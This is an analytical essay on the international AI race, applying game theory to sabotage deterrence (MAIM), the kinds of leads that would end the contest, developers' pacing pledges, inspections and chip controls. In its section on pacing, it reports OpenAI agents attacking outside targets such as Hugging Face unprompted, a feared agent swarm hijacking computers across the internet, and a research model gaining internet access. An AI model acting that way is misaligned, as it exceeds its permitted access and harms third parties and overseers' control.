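Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, attribute the danger of an all-out race to the expectation that whoever reaches AGI first will have an overwhelming and lasting advantage. An article on the legal website Lawfare makes a related objection to the word "race", which it says implies a finish line that competition in AI does not have. If both are right, governments could make cooperation easier by correcting an exaggerated belief in a decisive lead, without changing the technology or their rivals' intentions.

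### Sabotage in place of retaliation

A rival that could not retaliate after losing might try to stop the leader before it won. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a system of deterrence based on this, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). If one state tried to gain dominance through AI, others would sabotage its project, starting with cyberattacks on training runs and escalating to physical attacks on data centers if necessary.

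Sabotage would make betrayal less likely to win. In the earlier illustration, cooperation is not an equilibrium if betrayal has a 20% chance of winning. If sabotage could stop 60% of attempts, that chance would fall to 8% and cooperation would be an equilibrium again. Each side would still need to be at least 60% confident that the other would cooperate.

Mazarr and his colleagues at RAND doubt the threat is credible. They argue that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that advanced AI depends on a few enormous data centers that are hard to hide or bury, on companies with poor security, and on fragile supply chains. This is a good answer for now, because an attacker would not need to hit every target to cause a long delay. It would weaken if developers spread training across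 many sites or protected those sites better.

The RAND group's second objection is that intelligence about a rival's progress would be too unreliable to justify an attack. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) likewise argues that such progress is harder to observe than the MAIM proposal assumes. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that a rival makes a secret bid for dominance, and that intelligence agencies detect 80% of real bids but also raise a false alarm in 10% of the years without one. About 70% of their alarms would then be false, so a government that attacked at every alarm would usually be attacking a rival that had kept its word.

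Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor intelligence makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, whether or not states adopt MAIM. They propose to reduce the danger with inspections and a ladder of responses that starts with mild sabotage, so that an early mistake need not start a war. They also think that a recursion would take months or years, long enough for a rival to notice. The ladder is an improvement on a single massive attack. But a false alarm would still lead one side to sabotage a cooperating rival, and the rival might treat this as a betrayal and stop cooperating.

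There is also no obvious point at which to act, since AI takes over research gradually. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists a clear red line and a credible threat among the conditions for deterrence, and finds that the current proposal falls short. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that vague threats can work too. The United States has never said exactly which cyberattacks would bring a nuclear response, and no rival has used one to take down its power grid. But an attack like that would be sudden and visible, while a developer could automate a little more of its research each month.

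The RAND group also argues that a state loses its AI program whether it stops voluntarily or is attacked, so it might as well keep going. This is most convincing if the alternative to racing is having no program at all. Under an agreement to pace development, a state that cheated would risk losing a program it could have kept. Sabotage might therefore work better for enforcing an agreement than for replacing one. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves hope that it would lead states towards verifiable agreements.

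In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney argue that MAIM is less reliable than nuclear deterrence, partly because a victim might not know who had attacked it. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that sabotage can stop a project even if nobody learns who did it. Mazarr warns of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". He argues that nuclear deterrence kept the peace because neither side could gain by attacking first, whereas under MAIM each side must always be ready to do so.

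Delaney later estimated a 70% chance that China will expect American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If it does, he sees a 60% chance that Chinese attacks will delay American AI by at least six months, and if they do, a 60% chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. Together these imply a chance of about 25% that sabotage and threats will restrain the United States.

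Mazarr would rather have both countries promise not to attack each other's AI programs and make those programs harder to attack. Frelinger and Mueller also favor resilience. This conflicts with MAIM, which requires data centers to stay vulnerable. Strong protection could remove the last way to stop a cheater if a decisive lead is possible, but if no such lead is possible, keeping data centers vulnerable invites needless attacks.

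### Which leads would end the contest

| Kind of lead | What the rival can still do | Is the contest over? |
|---|---|---|
| A few months on similar models | Copy the leader, catch up or race | No |
| A much larger economy | Imitate the leader, trade with others and deter an invasion | No, as long as technology spreads |
| Military superiority that leaves the rival's nuclear forces intact | Protect its most vital interests | No, but the rival may lose lesser disputes |
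| Automated research that the rival can neither copy nor interrupt | Deter an invasion for the time being | Probably, as far as AI is concerned |
| The ability to disarm the rival at little risk | Almost nothing | Yes |

Current measurements show a lead of the first kind, together with an advantage in chips that could turn it into the fourth. For that to happen, the leader would need high returns to automated research, security good enough to prevent theft, and a rival that did not notice or could not respond. None of these is certain. The last kind of lead is the least likely, for the reasons Fearon gives.

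Even a lead in research might not last. RAND argues that countries or companies that lose the race to advanced AI could pull ahead later if they withstand the accidents and disruption it causes better than the winners do.

A lead that does not end the contest can still make cooperation harder. The side that is ahead might be more tempted to cheat because it could use a temporary advantage to win a territorial dispute or demand better terms in the next agreement. But the stakes are lower than in a contest for everything. Suppose nuclear weapons reduce the winner's prize in the earlier illustration from 40 points to 20 and leave the loser with 5 points instead of 0. If betrayal has a 10% chance of winning, the confidence each side needs in the other drops from 75% to 39%.

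A leader could also limit in advance what it would gain by winning. Delaney suggests that the United States could design its AI systems to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments, and to block any attempt to build a system without this rule. Unlike an ordinary promise to be generous after winning, such a rule might still bind the winner when its rivals could no longer enforce it. But China would need to be able to verify the rule, and Delaney doubts that the United States would be willing to limit itself this much.

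## What AI developers and governments have said and done

In January 2026 the heads of two leading AI companies said at Davos that they would like the AI race to slow down. According to the World Economic Forum's transcript, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought a "slightly slower pace" might help society get things right, but said it would take coordination. Dario Amodei of Anthropic thought AGI might be only a year or two away and wished it would take the five to ten years that Hassabis expected. Amodei said he couldn't simply slow down, because rivals abroad were building the same technology and an enforceable agreement with them would be very hard to reach. In another session, Hassabis was asked whether he would advocate a pause if every company and country joined, and he answered "I think so," according to Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help*.

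Transformer calls this a prisoner's dilemma, because each company would prefer to slow down but none will do it alone. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh read the same remarks as a sign that each firm would slow down if its rivals did, which makes the race a coordination problem when the risk is high. The remarks fit both games, since even players in a prisoner's dilemma would support a pause that bound everyone. It is unclear from Hassabis's answer whether his company would slow down if its rivals did but it was still free to race.

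Amodei said that if the United States stopped selling advanced chips to China, the competition would be between him and Hassabis, and he was "very confident" that the two of them could work it out. He was describing something like a stag hunt with Hassabis, in which there was enough trust to cooperate, and a rivalry with China, in which he would rather hold the other side back than rely on its promises.

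### The call to pace the frontier

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) called for the whole industry to slow down. His reasons were that AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside targets, including the AI platform Hugging Face, without anyone asking them to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones, but that an extra year or two would now be very useful.

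His plan has three steps. First, each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress, with government help because some coordination is legally difficult. Third, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for other companies.

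Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk backed the call the same day (Murphy, 2026, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*). Hassabis and Microsoft's Satya Nadella also backed it, according to Parekh (2026) in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*, while Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia had opposed a slowdown two days earlier. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed for pacing.

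Critics suspected a commercial motive. Fudenberg and Koh cite warnings from Doctorow and Horowitz that government intervention could mainly protect the leading companies. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed slowing down. Amodei writes in his essay that under coordinated pacing, developers would keep their commercial advantage and the United States would keep its lead.

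If the leaders would profit from a common limit, their support for it is weaker evidence that they fear a disaster. But they would also be more likely to comply, since they would lose less by doing so. Getting everyone else to comply would be harder, because a limit that preserves the current order favors whoever is in front.

### Why a promise may carry no information

As Aumann argued in 1990, a promise to cooperate gives the other player no information if a defector would make it too. In Skyrms's table, where the chance of another round is 0.6, player A gains if player B believes the promise, whether A means to keep it (7.5 instead of 4) or break it (7 instead of 5). If B gave A a 50% chance of cooperating before the promise, B should not change that estimate afterwards, and it is below the 67% B needs to justify cooperating.

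This does not apply to the hunters in Skyrms's original stag hunt, because a hunter who plans to catch a hare gains nothing by lying about it.

A promise can also help without revealing anything. If B believes A's promise to cooperate, A does better by keeping it (7.5) than by breaking it (7), so a promise may help two players who both want to cooperate settle on doing so. This may be partly why messages help people cooperate in laboratory games. In a true prisoner's dilemma, though, A would break a promise that B believed.

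A company that hoped to race while its rivals slowed down could therefore have made the same statements in September as one that wanted a mutual slowdown.

### What would be convincing

A sacrifice can be more informative than a promise if only a player who intends to cooperate would make it. In the same table, a defector gains 2 points by being believed. A cooperator gains 2.5, because it gets 7.5 with a trusting partner instead of the 5 it could get by defecting. If A visibly sacrifices something worth between 2 and 2.5 points, B can infer that A plans to cooperate, because a defector would lose more than it gained.

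The range depends on how long the future is and whether betrayal could win the contest. The last two rows use the earlier illustration with a prize of 40 points.

| Discount factor | Chance that betrayal wins | Defector's gain from being believed | Cooperator's gain | Convincing sacrifice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0 | 2 | 2.5 | 2 to 2.5 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 2 to 5 |
| 0.8 | 10% | 4.4 | 5 | 4.4 to 5 |
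| 0.8 | 12.5% | 5 | 5 | None |

When a decisive lead is possible, a developer has to make a large sacrifice to prove that it sincerely intends to cooperate. If betrayal has a 10% chance of winning, the developer would have to give up more than a whole round of mutual cooperation is worth.

### What the companies have given up

OpenAI has paused some of its work twice in response to its own safety problems. On August 18, it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (August 2026). From September 20 to October 1, it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet, as OpenAI explains in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). Neither pause depended on what its rivals did. The pauses are evidence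 that OpenAI will accept some delay to keep control of its models, but they are little evidence of whether it would slow down to match a competitor, because a company in a prisoner's dilemma would also stop to fix a dangerous fault.

OpenAI also kept competing in other ways. On September 29, with the second pause still in force, it announced a large set of products meant to make AI more independent, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). Altman said the company would put off selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions", though it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors.

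Anthropic made its main concessions on November 30. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law that would include speed limits on AI that improves AI, and describes some first steps that Anthropic is taking voluntarily. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research on making future models more capable. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic has also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

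The 14 days are much shorter than the 60 to 90 that Amodei wants the law to require, though The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could grow. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the offer to slowing a car from 90 to 85 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. On his optimistic assumption that a critical level is six model generations away, the waiting periods would total only 12 weeks. Anthropic's share price rose about 8% in early trading on the news, so investors do not seem to have considered the offer a heavy sacrifice.

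The six-week delay seems to give up more, since the best Chinese models are only months behind. But a rival would find it hard to interpret, because training runs also start late for technical reasons.

ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported in early November that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as a year before. This may be hypocrisy, but a company in a stag hunt would also race if it didn't trust its rivals to slow down.

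Amodei hopes some safety measures will spread without an agreement, through what he calls a race to the top. When new recruits have chosen Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This changes the payoffs, because a company that adopts the practice gains staff. This approach should work best for measures that barely slow a company down. Amodei admits that it also works best for whoever is in the lead, and that being in the lead accelerates the field.

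### Letting outsiders look inside

The best sacrifices would also make cheating harder. In the illustration with a prize of 40, suppose inspections at both developers cut the chance that betrayal wins from 10% to 5%. Each developer then needs 44% confidence in the other, down from 75%, even if neither learns anything about the other's intentions.

Inspectors need access to models that AI companies have not released to the public. Fudenberg and Koh cite 2026 work by METR, an independent evaluator, on the gap between the companies' released and internal capabilities. This gap is the source of the detection lag in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

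Embedded evaluators could shorten that lag. Under Amodei's proposal, they would check whether a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. He compares them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. By November, Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators.

A rival can learn more from an evaluator's report than from a promise. Suppose B thinks there is a 50% chance that A is cheating, and an evaluator inside A would catch 60% of cheats and never raise a false alarm. If the evaluator finds nothing, B should raise its confidence that A is not cheating from 50% to 71%, which is above the 67% needed for cooperation in Skyrms's table. This works only if B hears the result and trusts the evaluator.

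Both conditions are in doubt. On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that calls for outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. President Trump called it "morally binding", and Basu describes it as a formal version of self-regulation. Amodei said it was only "a start". Companies give up nothing by signing such a pact, so its value will depend on what the evaluators can see and whom they tell. The government's framework for vetting models before release does not help outsiders, because the White House planned to share it only with selected companies, according to Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*.

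It is also unclear what inspectors should measure. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, writes that recent growth in capabilities has come mostly from better algorithms. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and outsiders have typically overestimated such figures. An inspector who measured only chips or computing power could therefore miss a developer that broke an agreement by finding better methods. Kaplan also thinks computing power may be the most important resource for AI research, so counting chips would still be useful.

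### Chips, China and a British proposal

American policy towards China relies more on chip controls than on promises. A US rule that took effect on November 19 requires licenses for advanced chips in data centers, including those abroad, that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (November 2026). Anthropic has long wanted strict controls. Chhabra (2025), testifying for the company in the Senate, called access to chips and chipmaking tools the main controllable factor that could let China close the gap. In *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028*, Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI.

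Chip controls could make it easier for American companies to slow down together, because a Chinese rival would need longer to overtake them. But from China's point of view, the leader is cutting off the follower's supplies while proposing that everyone slow down. Amodei still rejects a pause, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) asks how China would react if the United States gained the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants. The theory of preventive war suggests that China might react badly even if it believed the United States meant no harm.

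Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* tries to combine the two approaches by recommending both faster work on verification technology for parties that distrust each other and a longer American lead to gain time and negotiating leverage. Dulles reasoned similarly about the arms race in 1955, but a lead is useful as leverage only if the leader is willing to trade some of it away.

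China has publicly objected to the chip controls. In its Global AI Governance Initiative (2023), it asks developers to keep AI under human control, but it also asserts every country's equal right to develop the technology and opposes technological monopolies and coercive measures that disrupt the supply of AI. In December 2024, DeepSeek and 16 other Chinese companies signed AI Safety Commitments, promising to have safety teams and to test their models before release. Neither document contains an offer to slow down if the United States does. Even if Chinese leaders favor human control of AI, they could see a pacing agreement that left the chip controls in place as a way to keep China behind the United States.

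Amodei notes that the White House has moved to establish a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could keep one side from mistaking the other's accident for an attack, but it cannot reveal a secret project.

On November 30, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (November 2026), his office says that Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. Almost any government could endorse human control without changing its plans, so its willingness to accept disclosure and independent checks would be better evidence of its intentions. Britain has not bound itself first, and Burnham indicated that the international principles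 should come before a dedicated British AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026).
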